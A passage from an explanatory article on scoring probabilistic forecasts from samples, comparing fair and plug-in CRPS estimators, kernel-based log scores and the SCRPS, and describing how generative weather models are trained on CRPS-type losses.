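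None of these experiments used the SCRPS as a training loss. Waghmare and Ziegel discuss it among scores that were designed for evaluation and have not been widely used for estimation. Its gradients suggest that training on it would be nearly as efficient as maximum likelihood and less sensitive to outliers, but would neglect unfitted regions as the log score does. The β-NLL remedy could also be applied to the SCRPS. Multiplying the score by σ, treated as a constant, would make its derivative in μ proportional to that of the CRPS, but its derivative in log σ would still grow with the size of the error.

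## Scoring a forecast known only through samples

Weather ensembles, Bayesian simulations and many generative models provide m draws, x₁ to xₘ, instead of a formula for the forecast distribution. We can estimate the CRPS and the SCRPS from the draws because both depend only on average distances, but the logarithmic score requires a density. We can see the difference with three ensemble members at 1, 2 and 4 °C and an observed temperature of 3 °C.

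### Constructing a density for the logarithmic score

A kernel density estimate places a small bell curve on each draw and averages the curves:

f̂(y) = (1/(mh)) Σ φ((y − xᵢ)/h).

The bandwidth h is the standard deviation of each curve. A common rule sets it to 1.06 m^(−1/5) times either the standard deviation of the draws or their interquartile range divided by 1.34, whichever is smaller. For the three temperatures, this gives a bandwidth of 0.95 °C and a logarithmic score of 1.74. The score would be 2.63 with a bandwidth of 0.5 °C and 12.2 with a bandwidth of 0.2 °C.

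More draws help in the middle of the distribution but much less in the tails. Suppose the forecast is standard normal and we have 1,000 draws at its 0.05%, 0.15%, …, 99.95% quantiles, a more regular sample than chance would produce. The rule then gives a bandwidth of about 0.27.

| Observation | Exact log score | h = 0.15 | h = 0.27 | h = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 1.03 |
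| 2 | 2.92 | 2.89 | 2.82 | 2.63 |
| 4 | 8.92 | 17.1 | 9.9 | 7.6 |

The largest draw is 3.29, so the estimated density at 4 comes almost entirely from the tails of a few bell curves, and their width determines the logarithmic score. The CRPS computed from the same draws for an observation of 4 matches the exact value of 3.44 to two decimals.

Jordan, Krüger and Lerch (2017), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts with scoringRules*, warn that kernel estimates are fragile in this way when the outcome falls in the tails. *Weighted scoringRules* (2023) repeats earlier advice to use the CRPS instead, particularly when m is small. It adds that versions of the logarithmic score that concentrate on extreme outcomes are likely to be even more sensitive to the bandwidth.

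**A fitted normal distribution.** A simpler substitute is a normal density with the mean and standard deviation of the draws. Its logarithmic score is

½ log 2π + ½ [(y − μ̂)²/σ̂² + 2 log σ̂],

where the expression in square brackets is the Dawid–Sebastiani score. Fitting a normal distribution and taking its logarithmic score therefore ranks forecasts exactly as the Dawid–Sebastiani score does. For the three temperatures, the fitted score is 1.44 if we divide by m − 1 when estimating the variance and 1.28 if we divide by m.

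With many draws this score is proper, but it ignores the shape of the forecast. Suppose half the members of a large ensemble are at −1 and half at 1. The fitted distribution is standard normal. An observation of 0 therefore scores 0.92, the best possible score for that spread, even though no member is near 0.

In small ensembles, errors in the estimated variance also make the score worse on average. If the draws and the observation come from the same normal distribution with standard deviation 1, the expected score is 1.57 with ten members and 1.44 with 50, compared with 1.42 for the exact density. With three members or fewer, the expected score is infinite because the estimated variance is too often close to zero.

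**Averaging known densities.** Bayesian models often allow a better method. Markov chain Monte Carlo, a standard way to fit these models, produces a sequence of parameter values θ₁ to θₘ that are plausible given the data. For each one, the model usually has a known forecast density, such as a normal density with a particular mean and standard deviation. Averaging these densities gives

f̂(y) = (1/m) Σ f(y | θᵢ).

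Averaging the predictive density over the sampled parameter values requires no bandwidth, but the average must be taken before the logarithm. If two parameter values give densities of 0.30 and 0.10 at the observation, the averaged forecast scores −log 0.20 = 1.61. Averaging the two separate scores gives 1.75, which is not the score of the forecast that was issued.

The method requires the densities f(y | θ), so it suits a model that draws parameters θ and then draws an outcome from a known distribution given θ. It is difficult to apply when the quantity of interest is a complicated function of the model's output, such as the largest of several simulated values.

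### Which approximations converge

Krüger, Lerch and colleagues (2020) studied when these substitutes approach the distribution behind the draws in *Predictive Inference Based on Markov Chain Monte Carlo Output*. They call an approximation consistent for a score if its divergence from that distribution goes to zero as m grows. Consistency concerns only how well the draws represent the forecast, so even a poor forecast can have a consistent approximation. Their results also cover dependent draws, such as those from a Markov chain, where each value usually resembles the one before.

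| Approximation | Log score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| Draws used as they are | No density | Converges for any forecast with a finite mean |
| Average of known densities | Proved for a bounded range and continuous densities, with the forecast density positive throughout | Converges for any forecast with a finite mean |
| Kernel density estimate | Proved under the same conditions, plus technical ones on the kernel, the bandwidth and the dependence between draws | Converges under the conditions for the log score |
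| Fitted normal | Fails unless the forecast is normal | Fails unless the forecast is normal |

The conditions for the logarithmic score are sufficient but may not be necessary, and Krüger and colleagues believe that averaging known densities works more generally than they could prove. For the Dawid–Sebastiani score, the draws themselves, the averaged densities and the fitted normal all converge if the variance is finite and positive.

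They then measured the errors in 1,000 repetitions of a simulation where the true forecast was a Student's t distribution with 14 degrees of freedom. Under the logarithmic score, the quality of the kernel estimate varied greatly between repetitions, even with many draws. Averaging known densities over only 50 parameter draws gave a lower median divergence under that score than a kernel estimate from 20,000 draws. Under the CRPS, averaging needed 150 draws to beat the same kernel estimate.

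Drawing an outcome from each known density adds randomness for no benefit. Krüger and colleagues proved that, for any number of draws m, averaging the densities gives an expected CRPS divergence at least as low as using the simulated outcomes. They also tested the methods on forecasts of US economic growth for 74 quarters, running the simulation 16 times with different random seeds. Averaging the densities again gave the most stable scores, and the kernel estimate did poorly with few draws.

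The choice between the kernel and averaged-density versions of the logarithmic score matters less when there are many draws and the observation is not unusual. Jordan and colleagues scored forecasts of US growth in the four quarters of 2014 using 20,000 draws, and the two versions differed by at most 0.04. The largest difference came in the first quarter, which also had by far the worst score.

### Two estimates of the CRPS

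The CRPS is E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|. The members at 1, 2 and 4 °C are 2, 1 and 1 °C from the observation of 3 °C, so the first term is 4/3 °C. The distances between pairs of members are 1, 2 and 3 °C. There are two ways to estimate E|X − X′| from these distances.

The plug-in estimate treats the ensemble as a distribution that gives each member a probability of 1/m. Two independent draws from that distribution can be the same member, so we average over all m² = 9 ordered pairs. The three distances each count twice, and the three pairs of a member with itself contribute zero. The spread is 12/9 = 1.333, and the CRPS is

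1.333 − ½ × 1.333 = 0.667 °C.

The fair estimate leaves out the pairs of a member with itself and divides by m(m − 1) = 6. The spread is then 12/6 = 2, and the CRPS is

1.333 − ½ × 2 = 0.333 °C.

If the members are independent draws from some distribution F, the fair spread has the right expected value, and so does the fair CRPS. The plug-in spread is too small on average by a factor of 1 − 1/m. With D for the expected spread of F, the expected plug-in score is

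CRPS of F + D/(2m).

If F is correct, its expected CRPS is D/2, so the plug-in score is on average too high by a fraction 1/m, which is 10% with 10 members and 2% with 50.

Plug-in scores can rank a worse forecast first when ensembles differ in size. Suppose the truth is standard normal. One forecaster draws 10 members from the correct distribution, and another draws 50 from a normal distribution whose standard deviation is 50% too large. The expected plug-in scores are 0.621 and 0.609, and since lower is better, the flawed forecast ranks first. The expected fair scores are 0.564 and 0.592, which rank the correct forecast first.

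Even when all ensembles are the same size, the plug-in score rewards narrow forecasts if the members are random draws. The weight on the expected spread is only ½(1 − 1/m), which is 0.4 with five members. An earlier section showed that, at this weight, a forecaster does best by reporting a standard deviation of 1.4 °C when the true value is 2 °C. The best value is 1.65 °C with ten members and 1.92 °C with 50.

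### Sorting instead of comparing every pair

With 20,000 draws, there are 400 million ordered pairs. Sorting the draws avoids comparing them all. If x₍₁₎ ≤ … ≤ x₍ₘ₎ are the sorted members, the plug-in CRPS is

(2/m²) Σ (x₍ᵢ₎ − y)(m·1{y < x₍ᵢ₎} − i + ½).

In the example, the three terms of the sum are (−2)(−0.5) = 1, (−1)(−1.5) = 1.5 and (1)(0.5) = 0.5. They add up to 3, and 2/9 × 3 = 0.667 as before. Sorting takes steps proportional to m log m, and the sum takes m more.

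scoringrules' *Ensemble forecasts*, a page of the Python library's documentation, gives the corresponding formula for the fair score:

(2/m) Σ (x₍ᵢ₎ − y)(1{y ≤ x₍ᵢ₎} − (i − 1)/(m − 1)).

Only the middle member contributes in the example, and the result is 2/3 × 0.5 = 0.333.

The expected spread can be computed from the sorted members too. Its unbiased estimate is

D̂ = 2/(m(m − 1)) × Σ (2i − m − 1) x₍ᵢ₎,

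or 2/6 × (−2 + 0 + 8) = 2 in the example. Dividing D̂ by 2m and subtracting the result from the plug-in CRPS gives the fair CRPS: 0.667 − 2/6 = 0.333. This is useful with software that offers only the plug-in version.

### Judging the ensemble or the distribution behind it

The plug-in score is right when the ensemble itself is the forecast. A user who receives only three temperatures must decide from those three, and a larger ensemble would be more useful. For this reason, scoringrules uses the plug-in version by default. The fair score is right when the members are a sample and we want to assess the system that produced them, for instance to predict how it would perform with more members.

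The sorted formulas show what each score rewards if a forecaster can choose the members. Under the plug-in score, the forecaster does best by placing the i-th of m members at the (i − ½)/m quantile of the distribution they believe in. With five members, these are the 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% quantiles. They summarize the distribution well but do not resemble a random sample. For a normal distribution, they are on average about 9% further apart than random draws.

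The fair score is unsafe when someone has chosen the ensemble members. In the example, the observation is above the lowest member, so moving that member from 1 °C to −100 °C leaves the fair CRPS at 0.333, while the plug-in CRPS rises from 0.667 to 11.9. The absurd member would worsen the fair score only if the observation fell below it. When the observation is almost certain to fall inside the ensemble, the fair score therefore gives a forecaster little reason not to move the outermost members further out. It should be used only when the members are known to be independent draws.

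*Stress-Testing Dynamical and Generative Downscaling Using Subseasonal Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (Lima, Koukoula and colleagues, 2026) uses the fair score to compare a physics-based weather model with a generative model on two extreme rainfall events in Switzerland. The fair score suited this comparison because the generative model needed less computing and could produce more members, which would have given it an advantage under a plug-in score regardless of the quality of each member. For a single run, the fair formula would divide by zero, so the paper uses the absolute error instead, which treats the run as a point forecast. If the run were a random draw from a correct distribution, its expected absolute error would be D, twice the expected fair score of an ensemble from the same distribution.

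Krüger and colleagues consider the correction less helpful for Markov chain Monte Carlo. A simulation usually provides thousands of draws, and with 5,000 independent draws the plug-in bias for a correct forecast would be only 0.02%. Because the simulation's draws are dependent, the fair formula doesn't remove the bias exactly.

### Estimating the SCRPS

The SCRPS is A/D + ½ log D, where A is the expected distance to the observation. We can estimate A by 4/3 and use either estimate of D:

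- with the plug-in spread, 1.333/1.333 + ½ log 1.333 = 1.144,
- with the unbiased spread, 1.333/2 + ½ log 2 = 1.013.

The first number is the exact SCRPS of the three-point ensemble, so it is the right one for judging the ensemble as issued. The second estimates the SCRPS of the distribution the ensemble was drawn from. It is not a fair score because, although its estimates of A and D are unbiased, the ratio and the logarithm introduce a bias.

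No other formula based on a fixed number of draws can remove the bias for every forecast. To see why, consider a forecast that gives probability p to 1 mm of rain and 1 − p to none. With m draws there are 2ᵐ possible samples, and the probability of each is a product of m factors, each p or 1 − p. The expected value of any estimate is therefore a polynomial in p. On a dry day, A is p and D is 2p(1 − p), so the CRPS is p². Two draws are enough to estimate that without bias. The SCRPS is

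1/(2(1 − p)) + ½ log(2p(1 − p)),

which goes to minus infinity as p goes to zero. A polynomial cannot do this, so its values must differ from the SCRPS for some p.

The table shows the size of the bias when the observation and the members are independent draws from the same standard normal distribution. The SCRPS entries for finite m are close approximations.

| Members | CRPS, plug-in | CRPS, fair | SCRPS, plug-in spread | SCRPS, unbiased spread |
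|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.752 | 0.564 | 1.92 | 1.41 |
| 5 | 0.677 | 0.564 | 1.31 | 1.14 |
| 10 | 0.621 | 0.564 | 1.15 | 1.08 |
| 20 | 0.592 | 0.564 | 1.10 | 1.07 |
| 50 | 0.575 | 0.564 | 1.07 | 1.06 |
| Exact | 0.564 | 0.564 | 1.06 | 1.06 |

With two members, the expected value of either SCRPS estimate is infinite. The members can fall very close together while the observation is some distance away, and the average of one over the distance between the members diverges.

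For ten members, using the unbiased spread reduces the bias from 0.085 to 0.023. The bias in the table would be the same for any standard deviation, because rescaling everything adds the same constant to the estimate and to the exact score. When all ensembles have the same size, much of the bias therefore cancels in comparisons, but some remains because noise in the estimated spread affects the ratio A/D more when that ratio is large, as it is for an overconfident forecast.

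To compare ensembles of different sizes by the SCRPS, we can draw the same number of members at random from each. This makes the remaining bias similar for all of them but discards some members. If new draws take little compute, it is better to generate more.

### Members that coincide

The CRPS and the SCRPS can both be computed when a few members are identical, since the distance between two members can be zero. But the SCRPS is undefined when all members are identical, which is common in rainfall forecasts because every member can be dry. If a forecast gives a 10% probability of rain, all members of a ten-member ensemble will be dry 35% of the time, and all members of a 50-member ensemble 0.5% of the time.

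The fitted normal distribution fails only when every member is the same, but the kernel estimate can fail sooner. If more than three quarters of the members are exactly zero, the interquartile range is zero, so the usual rule sets the bandwidth to zero.

Dropping the undefined cases narrows the comparison, even if they are dropped for every forecaster. In a rainfall example from Innsbruck with 11-member ensembles, Jordan and colleagues omitted cases with zero spread for all the models, because their regression used the logarithm of the ensemble's standard deviation. All the models were therefore compared on the same cases, but these excluded the ones in which the ensemble's members all agreed. Dropping undefined cases for only one forecaster would be worse, since that forecaster could avoid difficult days by submitting identical members.

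The corrected score from an earlier section, (A + γ)/(D + γ) + ½ log(D + γ), does not require dropping any cases. With γ = 0.1 mm, an ensemble whose members are all dry scores −0.15 on a dry day and 99.8 on a day with 10 mm of rain. Anyone using this score should choose γ before seeing the results, because the ranking of forecasts can depend on it.

### How many draws to use

An estimated score has random error as well as bias. For a standard normal forecast and an observation at its mean, the exact CRPS is 0.234, and the standard deviation of the fair estimate is about 0.23/√m, or 0.023 with 100 draws and 0.0023 with 10,000. Averaging over many cases with independent draws largely cancels these errors but leaves the bias. For a large test set, 100 draws per case may therefore be plenty for the fair CRPS, while the plug-in CRPS would still be 1% too high for a correct forecast.

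To check whether the number of draws, m, is large enough, we can repeat the whole evaluation with new draws. If the difference between two forecasters' scores changes noticeably, m is too small. For the SCRPS and the logarithmic score, we should also repeat the evaluation with twice as many draws, because two runs of the same size can agree closely and still share a bias.

Some users keep only every tenth or hundredth draw from a Markov chain to make the remaining draws less dependent. Krüger and colleagues found that this makes sense only if a small sample is needed and the user averages known densities. A small sample can save storage. It also saves time when averaging normal densities, because the exact CRPS of an average of m such densities requires about m² calculations, although numerical integration is faster.

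### Software

In R, the package scoringRules handles forecasts given as formulas or draws. Jordan, Krueger and colleagues, in *Scoring Rules for Parametric and Simulated Distribution Forecasts*, document version 1.1.3, built in July 2026. For draws, its main functions are:

- `crps_sample`, which computes the plug-in CRPS by default and has no option for the fair version,
- `logs_sample`, which always uses a kernel density estimate, with the bandwidth rule given above unless the user supplies another value,
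- `dss_sample`, which computes the Dawid–Sebastiani score.

To average known normal densities instead, the user passes their means and standard deviations to `logs` or `crps` as a mixture of normal distributions.

The Python library scoringrules offers several estimators in its function `crps_ensemble`, including `"fair"` and the sorted plug-in formula `"qd"`. Another Python library, earthkit-meteo, uses the plug-in version by default in `earthkit.meteo.score.crps_from_ensemble` and the fair version with `method='fair'`. Its documentation labels the function experimental.

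The R package loo calculates the SCRPS with the function `scrps`. According to the documentation from Stan, a Bayesian modelling project, the function requires two sets of draws from the same forecast. It estimates the expected spread from the distances between corresponding draws. If a user generates both sets from the same list of parameter values, corresponding draws share a parameter value and tend to be too close together. The function therefore shuffles one set before calculating the distances. Repeating the shuffle with the `permutations` argument makes the estimate more precise.

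The results from loo need a change of sign to be read as losses. In the documentation's example, which predicts children's test scores, the average CRPS is −10.23, so the loss is 10.23. The SCRPS needs the same change because loo uses Bolin and Wallin's original sign convention.

If no ready-made function is available, we can compute the SCRPS from the samples' mean distance to the observation and the sorted formula for D̂. We can test the program on the three-member ensemble, for which the score should be 1.013 with the unbiased spread and 1.144 with the plug-in spread.

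## Training a generative model that has no density to evaluate

A sample-based generative model takes an input and a vector of random numbers ε and returns one possible outcome, x = g(input, ε). New random numbers give another draw. The logarithmic score needs the density of these outcomes at the observed value y, which the network does not supply. If the outcome and ε are both single numbers and g increases with ε, the density at y is φ(ε)/g′(ε), where φ is the density of ε and both terms are evaluated at the ε that produces y. An ordinary network provides no way to find that ε from y. When ε is a vector, many values of it may produce the same outcome, and the density would have to add up the contributions of all of them.

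A generative model that turns random noise into forecasts has no density if the noise has fewer dimensions than the outcome. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) presents a global weather model that turns 32 random numbers into 87 million outputs. For a given input, its possible forecasts form a 32-dimensional surface in a space of 87 million dimensions. The real weather will almost certainly lie off that surface, so the logarithmic score would be infinite however good the forecasts were. The CRPS stays finite because it is computed only from distances among draws and observations.

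### One training step with the CRPS

A training step for one input and its observed outcome y runs as follows.

1. Draw M noise vectors and run the network once with each, which gives the draws x₁ to x_M.
2. Compute the fair CRPS of these draws, using the formula from the previous section.
3. Differentiate the loss with respect to each draw, and then, by the chain rule, with respect to the network's weights. The noise vectors stay fixed, so each draw is an ordinary differentiable function of the weights.
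4. Change the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

With two draws, the fair loss is

½(|x₁ − y| + |x₂ − y| − |x₁ − x₂|).

This is the distance from the observation to the interval between the two draws, or zero if the observation falls inside it. Suppose the model is x = m + sε, with m = 15 °C and s = 2 °C, and the noise values are −0.5 and 1. The draws are then 14 and 17 °C. If the observation is 18 °C, the loss is 1 °C, and only the upper draw, where ε = 1, affects it. The derivative is −1 with respect to m and −ε = −1 with respect to s, so the gradient step raises both. If the observation is 16 °C, the loss is zero and neither parameter changes.

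A single step like this is crude, but the average over many steps is exact. Let F be the model's distribution function and G the true one. With two draws, the average derivative of the loss with respect to a draw at x is

G(x) − F(x).

If the model puts too much probability below x, the derivative is negative and training pushes the draw upwards. The derivative is zero everywhere only when F equals G. More draws per step make the gradient less noisy without changing its direction on average.

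The training step needs at least two draws because spread cannot be estimated from one. Without the spread term, training would pull every draw towards the median of the outcomes, and the network's output would stop depending on its noise input.

Using the plug-in formula with two draws is a less obvious mistake. It halves the term that rewards spread, so in the running example, where the true standard deviation is 2 °C, reporting a standard deviation of 0.76 °C would give the best expected score.

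*Distribution-Free Data Uncertainty for Neural Network Regression* (Kelen, Jung and colleagues, 2025) uses this procedure for ordinary regression. One part of the network processes the input once. A smaller part takes the result and fresh random numbers and runs once per draw, so extra draws take little computation. Kelen, Jung and colleagues derive a fair loss that sorts the draws instead of comparing all pairs. They note that the uncorrected loss underestimates the variance. They call the resulting model underconfident, but a model that reports too little variance is overconfident.

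Training data usually contain only one outcome for each input. Kelen and colleagues argue that the network can still learn a distribution, because similar inputs share weights and their outcomes accumulate, as in ordinary regression. They motivate the method with rainfall, where a forecast of 10 mm might mean 10 mm for certain or a 10% chance of a 100 mm storm. A normal distribution describes the second case badly.

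The main competing method is the mixture density network, which outputs a mixture of normal distributions and therefore has a density. The paper's implementation of it scored much better than earlier publications had reported. So forecasting a single outcome doesn't require giving up the density.

### Weather models trained on the CRPS

A flexible density is much harder to build for a global weather map with millions of values, and CRPS training has spread furthest in this area. In *AIFS-CRPS*, Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024) trained a network with 229 million parameters at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The network predicts the weather six hours ahead, then uses that prediction as its next input. Random numbers enter at every point of its internal grid and modify its normalisation layers, which rescale the signals passing through. Training began with single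 steps and ended with chains of twelve, covering 72 hours. The roughly 1° version used four draws per step, and the 0.25° version used two to save computation.

Their loss is not quite the fair CRPS. If every draw but one equals the observation, the remaining draw can take any value without changing the fair loss. With two draws, this happens whenever one of them hits the observation exactly. Such ties are unlikely with precise numbers, but large networks usually train with 16-bit numbers, which are coarse enough to make them more common. Lang and colleagues therefore mix the two estimates,

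0.95 × fair CRPS + 0.05 × plug-in CRPS,

and call the result the almost fair CRPS. With two draws, it adds 1.25% of the distance between them to the fair loss. If one draw is exactly right and the other is off by 100 °C, the fair loss is zero and the almost fair loss is 1.25 °C. The price is a slight preference for narrow forecasts. For a true standard deviation of 2 °C, the best value to report becomes 1.90 °C with two draws and 1.95 °C with four.

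Lang and colleagues compared the new model's 50-member forecasts from February to September 2024 with those of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, which has a finer resolution of 9 km. The new model's scores were 5–20% better for most upper-air variables. Its individual forecasts also kept realistic small-scale detail for 15 days, whereas those from a version trained on squared error blurred with time. It did worse high in the atmosphere, which is related to the weights in the loss. They attribute its excessive spread for some variables to starting conditions designed for the less accurate physical model.

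ECMWF put the model into operation as AIFS ENS, with 51 members, on 1 July 2025 (ECMWF, 2025). ECMWF's *AIFS ENS 2.0* describes the version that replaced it on 12 May 2026. The method is appealing partly because it is fast. A CRPS-trained model produces each forecast step in one run of the network, while diffusion models, the main competitors, remove noise gradually over many runs. ECMWF's *AIFS ENS becomes operational* reports that AIFS-CRPS was also more accurate than diffusion-based models in tests, and names NVIDIA's FourCastNet 3 and Google DeepMind's Functional Generative Networks (FGN) as later adopters of CRPS training.

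Alet and colleagues trained four copies of FGN, the model with 32 random numbers, using the fair CRPS with two draws per training step. They compared it with GenCast, DeepMind's earlier diffusion model. FGN had the better CRPS on 99.9% of the combinations of variable, height and lead time, by 6.5% on average. It produced a 15-day forecast eight times as fast, although it was the larger network and made twice as many forecast steps. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the loss, because FGN also had more parameters and combined several networks. A version of FGN without these advantages still beat GenCast in almost all cases.

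The latest model in this line is WeatherNext 3 (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026). It runs operationally, starts a new 64-member forecast every hour, and predicts surface weather at a resolution of 0.1°. Its loss is again the CRPS of each variable at each place and time.

Rasp and colleagues faced the overconfidence described earlier for Gaussian models, which comes from fitting the spread to errors on the training data. They counter it with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network. During training, all draws in a step share the same switched-off parts, so dropout cannot create spread between them. In operation, each draw has different parts switched off, which widens the ensemble.

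### What a sum of CRPS values leaves open

All these weather models add up the CRPS over places and variables. The sum is lowest when the marginal distribution of each variable at each place is right, and it does not depend on how the values vary together. Alet and colleagues point out that a separate model for every location could minimise this loss without capturing any connection between neighbouring places.

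Suppose temperatures at two stations are normal with standard deviation 1 and correlation 0.8. A forecast with the right marginals and no correlation has the same expected summed CRPS as the true distribution. But it implies a standard deviation of 1.41 for the difference between the stations, when the true value is 0.63. Scoring that difference exposes the error, because the expected CRPS is 0.44 for this forecast and 0.36 for the true distribution.

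Lang, Leutbecher and Maciel (2025) demonstrate the same limitation in *A multi-scale loss formulation for learning a probabilistic model*, using sine waves of equal height with random starting points as forecasts and observations. At any one location, the distribution of values is the same for long waves and short ones, so the ordinary loss did not identify the correct wavelength. When they split each wave into a smoothed part and finer remainders and scored the parts separately, the loss was lowest at the correct wavelength.

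AIFS-CRPS computed its new loss on two parts of each map, a version smoothed over about eight grid spacings and the difference between the original and the smoothed version. Forecasts for every day of 2019 had almost identical CRPS values with the old and new losses, but the maps differed in quality. Maps from the old loss contained too much small-scale variation, visible as wiggly contour lines, and the new loss reduced it.

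FGN captured much of the joint structure without any such addition. Its CRPS was 8.7% better than GenCast's for regional averages and 7.5% better for regional maxima, although GenCast learns the joint distribution explicitly. Alet and colleagues suspect the architecture is responsible. The same 32 random numbers influence the whole globe, so the network can't vary the forecast for each place independently, and the easiest way to get all the marginals right may be to learn how places vary together.

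This explanation came after the fact and is not a guarantee. The forecasts also showed faint honeycomb patterns in some variables, which may mean that using 32 numbers makes neighbouring places too strongly correlated. AIFS-CRPS, which adds noise separately at each internal grid point, had the opposite problem, with too much local variation. Anyone who trains on marginals should therefore check regional averages, differences between places and the amount of detail at each scale.

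### The energy score

The energy score judges all the values jointly. It replaces the absolute differences in the CRPS with distances between vectors:

E‖X − y‖ − ½E‖X − X′‖.

Some papers define the score as twice this quantity. The score is strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean distance from the origin, so in principle it identifies the whole joint distribution. We can estimate it from draws with the fair formula and train on it as with the CRPS.

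In practice, it reacts weakly to errors in dependence, which led Roordink and Hess to develop their alternative. The table illustrates this for the two stations by comparing the forecast that ignores the correlation with one that has the right correlation but overstates both standard deviations by 38%.

| Error in the forecast | Energy score divergence | Log score divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation 0 instead of 0.8 | 0.025 | 0.51 |
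| Both standard deviations 38% too large | 0.025 | 0.17 |

The energy score penalises the two errors equally, while the logarithmic score penalises the missing correlation three times as much as the excess spread. The missing correlation worsens the expected energy score by only 3% from the correct forecast's 0.84. With few draws and small batches of data, noise can easily hide such a difference. Scoring the difference between the stations raised the penalty for the same error to 23%. If we know which relationships matter, adding scores for them may therefore work better than relying on one joint score.

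Under a proper score, the true distribution has the best expected loss, but training may not find it. *Training Calibrated Conditional Generative Models with a Sample-Only Coverage Loss* (Remy, Rossellini and colleagues, 2026) reports a simple Gaussian example in which the energy score hardly changes with the model's spread while the model's mean is still wrong.

The loss that Remy and colleagues published in November 2026 checks coverage directly. For each case, they pick a reference point and compute the share of the model's draws that lie closer to it than the true outcome does. If the model is right, this share is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, so the loss penalises departures from an even distribution. With only one rule for picking reference points, forecasts that are too wide for some inputs could offset forecasts that are too narrow for others. They therefore compute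 the penalty separately for many rules and take the average. They prove that this average is zero only for the true distribution, given a suitable collection of rules and conditions on the densities.

They tested it on three problems of reconstructing images from indirect measurements. In each, they started with a strongly overconfident diffusion model and continued training it with its usual loss plus the energy score, the summed CRPS or the coverage loss. A separate calibration measure, the Mira score, is 0.67 for a calibrated model and lower for an overconfident one. On a scattering problem, the Mira score was 0.53 with the energy score, 0.57 with the summed CRPS and 0.68 with the coverage loss. The energy score, which evaluates the joint distribution, therefore did no better there than the summed CRPS, which evaluates only the marginals.

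On a fluid-flow problem, each of the three additions produced a calibrated model. On magnetic resonance images, only the coverage loss did so according to the Mira score. However, the energy score gave the smallest coverage error, and the coverage loss lost its advantage when the diffusion model used more steps than in training. These experiments used the scores to correct an existing model, so they do not show how well calibrated a model would be if it were trained on the energy score from the start.

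### The SCRPS as a training loss

Local scale invariance makes the SCRPS attractive as a training loss if calm and stormy days matter equally. But as of December 2026, no published example of a network trained on it had been found. The closest is a conference talk, listed in CARMIN.tv's *Mathematical Methods of Modern Statistics 2*, that connects the SCRPS with parameter estimation in spatial statistics. *Physics-informed random neural architectures on compact boundaryless multiply connected manifolds* (2026) reports a "scaled CRPS", but uses it only for evaluation. This is yet another quantity with that name, a model's CRPS divided by a benchmark's.

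One reason for caution in training with the SCRPS is that its estimated gradients can be biased. The score is A/D + ½ log D, where A is the mean distance to the observation and D is the expected spread. The average of many estimated gradients points towards the minimum of the expected estimated loss, which is not at the true distribution. Suppose the true standard deviation is 2 °C and we estimate D from three draws and A from separate ones. The estimate D̂ is sometimes very small, so the average of 1/D̂ is 1.57 times 1/D, and the standard deviation that minimises the expected loss is about 2.7 °C. With ten draws it is about 2.1 °C. With two draws, the usual number for large weather models, the expected loss is infinite, as noted earlier, so it has no minimum.

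A single training step can also be very large. If two draws fall at 17.00 and 17.01 °C and the observation is 18 °C, the derivative of the estimated SCRPS is about −9,950 for the upper draw and 9,850 for the lower one, so the step would push them far apart. Under the fair CRPS, the derivatives are −1 and 0.

The third problem is that the loss has no lower bound, so a network that can reproduce its training outcomes exactly could decrease the loss without limit. The earlier correction with the constant γ restores a lower bound and limits the size of the steps, but it does not remove the bias.

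Most existing systems deal with scale more simply. In *Proper Scoring Rule-based Diffusion for Probabilistic Weather Forecasting*, Park, Nam and colleagues (2026) divide each target variable by its standard deviation in the training data. For models that predict the change from the current weather, they use the standard deviation of that change. Variables in different units then count about equally, and because the divisor is fixed in advance, the loss remains proper and the fair estimate stays unbiased.

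Designers can also assign fixed weights to variables, but the results can be sensitive to them. AIFS-CRPS weighted upper-air variables by air pressure, so a variable at 50 hPa, about 20 km up, counted one twentieth as much as one at 1,000 hPa, near the ground. Lang and colleagues believe this caused the poor forecasts high in the atmosphere, which were worse in the version without a minimum weight. In FGN, the honeycomb patterns tended to appear in variables with small weights.

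Neither method equalises different inputs, so the same relative error is still penalised more on a stormy day than on a calm one. One could divide each case's fair CRPS by the model's spread, estimated from separate draws and treated as a constant when differentiating. The average gradient for each input would still be zero when the forecast matches the true distribution, without the bias of the SCRPS. Small errors in the mean would carry the same weight as under the SCRPS. These properties follow from the formulas but need testing, and the divisor would need a lower limit. Like the SCRPS, this method would also tend to give little weight to inputs that the network has not yet learned to fit.

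### Keeping a likelihood

Someone who wants the logarithmic score can choose a generator that supplies a density. A normalising flow builds g from invertible layers and uses as many random numbers as there are outputs. The log density at y is then

log p(ε) − log |det J|, where g(ε) = y

and J is the matrix of derivatives of g with respect to ε. For x = m + sε, this gives the normal density. The determinant takes about n³ operations for n outputs in general, so designers use layers with determinants that are easy to compute. This restricts the architecture, and the model above with 32 random numbers and 87 million outputs is ruled out. In return, the flow allows exact maximum likelihood and one-step sampling.

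The evidence on how well calibrated flows are is mixed. Remy and colleagues cite earlier work that found that flows are often overconfident. But on their own four low-dimensional test problems, flows trained on the logarithmic score were already nearly calibrated, and adding calibration losses brought few significant improvements.

A second approach bounds the likelihood instead of computing it. The model draws hidden random numbers z and then draws the outcome from a known density p(y | z), such as a normal distribution centred on the network's output. Its density is the average of p(y | z) over z, which is usually too expensive to compute. A second network therefore proposes a distribution q(z) of hidden values that could have produced y. For any such q,

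−log p(y) ≤ E[log q(z) − log p(z) − log p(y | z)],

where z is drawn from q. Variational autoencoders train both networks by minimising the right-hand side.

The bound equals the exact logarithmic score only if q is the exact distribution of z given y. Suppose z is standard normal, y is z plus standard normal noise, and the observation is 2. The exact score is 2.27. The exact q has mean 1 and variance ½. If q has the same mean but variance 1, the bound is 2.42. The gap differs between models, so comparing two models by their bounds can rank them wrongly. The method also needs the density p(y | z), which doesn't exist for a network that outputs draws of y directly.

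### Score matching and diffusion

Score matching replaces the likelihood with the derivative-based score that Hyvärinen proposed, described earlier, and so learns the slope of the log density. Diffusion models do this with corrupted outcomes. In the notation of Park and colleagues, they mix the true outcome X with normal noise ε,

X_t = (1 − t)X + tε,

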